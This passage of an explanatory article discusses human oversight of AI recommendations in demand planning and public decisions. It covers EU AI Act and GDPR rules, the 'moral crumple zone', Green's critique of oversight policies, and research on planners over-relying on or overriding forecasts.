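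These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

The list covers uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, including systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or public benefits, and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Radiology software usually falls under the rules for medical devices. Ordinary demand planning, such as forecasting yogurt sales or ordering wiper blades, is generally not covered. A retailer may let its planners override AI recommendations, but Article 14 doesn't require it to.

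The high-risk list covers some software close to planning, including AI that allocates work according to people's behavior or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A warehouse scheduling system that predicts which workers will be late and assigns shifts accordingly could therefore be high-risk, even if the forecast of how many workers the warehouse needs is not. An AI system that rates planners on the quality of their overrides could also be high-risk, because it evaluates their performance.

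The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example. The article allows exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent. In that case the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

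EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so how far people follow a recommendation can determine which rules apply to the system that makes it. European data protection authorities say that a human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token gesture, such as a bank employee approving every refusal the software proposes, isn't enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

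Article 22 protects the person a decision is about, so it too has little bearing on demand planning, where decisions are about stock, such as an order for 90 bottles of lemonade.

### The nearest human

Requiring a person to oversee a system also provides someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened, and this "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organization behind it.

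One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when flying was most difficult. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the decisions of the people who designed the plane and the training.

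Cummings describes an even clearer mismatch between responsibility and control. During the Iraq War, the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In principle, its operators could have prevented each death by vetoing the computer's solution, but they had ten seconds to do so, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training.

Cummings is mainly concerned with a different effect. A computer can act as a "moral buffer" that makes operators feel less responsible for harm, because they are far from the people harmed and the machine seems to be in charge. Both effects can occur in the same workplace. A planner with only seconds for each forecast may feel that the software is making the decisions, then learn in a meeting that everyone else thinks the planner made them.

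Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The policies also do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to use. If a benefits agency knows that its software often wrongly accuses people of fraud, having a caseworker approve each accusation may help the agency keep software it ought to abandon.

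Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification. Agencies would therefore have to test whether their staff catch errors instead of assuming that they do.

Working conditions strengthen Green's argument. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. A reviewer expected to clear 200 cases a day can't investigate many of them, however conscientious they are.

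The reply to Green is that people can oversee a system well if they have real authority over the decision. The physicians in the sepsis simulation stopped most of the dangerous doses. The Colorado social workers could overrule the risk score, and children were safer when the teams could see it. Cohen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, describe research on retail staff scheduling in which store managers' changes to the software's plans were associated with higher labor productivity. The managers knew local conditions, what individual employees could do, and which of the system's constraints they could bend. These managers may also have run better stores for other reasons, so their changes may not have caused all of the difference.

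Making one named person responsible for a decision may also help. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible, because people tend to feel less responsible for work they share. If sales, marketing, finance and planning all agree on a forecast, nobody in particular has to check it. But the evidence for naming one person is mostly indirect. Each student in the flight simulation worked alone, so the experiment tested the effect of having to justify themselves and didn't compare one person overseeing a system with four.

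The reply works best where overseers have time, relevant information and the power to act, and Green's objection is strongest where they have none of these. Many planners can change a forecast but lack the time and information to do this well for thousands of products. Holding them responsible for every number would put them in Elish's crumple zone, but holding them responsible for 50 important products might improve the forecasts for those products.

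### Following the system to stay safe

Operations researchers have begun to warn that blame can also make people in supply chains rely too much on AI. Cohen, Dai and colleagues cite experiments by Nikpayam and colleagues (2024) in which managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting an AI's advice, even when they were right to reject it. This discourages people from overriding the AI even when doing so would be useful.

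Hosseini Dolatabad discusses the same article in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* and writes that employees may follow a recommendation because it feels safer than challenging it, rather than because they trust it. Authority could then gradually move from people to the system without anyone deciding that it should. Hosseini Dolatabad is particularly concerned about decisions such as selecting a supplier, where a harmful or weak choice may get less scrutiny because it came from a system that looks objective.

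The warning is plausible, but neither article measures how common such defensive reliance is among planners. The frequent overrides at the car parts retailer and the multinational drug company suggest that it is far from universal. In some companies, overriding may be the safer choice. A planner whose bosses see unchanged forecasts as laziness has a reason to change a few, and a merchant may expect more trouble over a missing part than over one that sits unsold for three years.

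A company could find out whether its incentives encourage planners to override forecasts or accept them by checking which decisions come up in its review meetings. Suppose a planner overrides 20 forecasts in a month and makes eight of them worse. The planner also accepts five bad forecasts despite having information that should have led to a change. The planner will learn to override less if the meeting covers only the eight failed overrides, and more if it covers only the five missed corrections. Reviewing a random sample of all the forecasts, changed and unchanged, would give the planner less reason to favor either choice.
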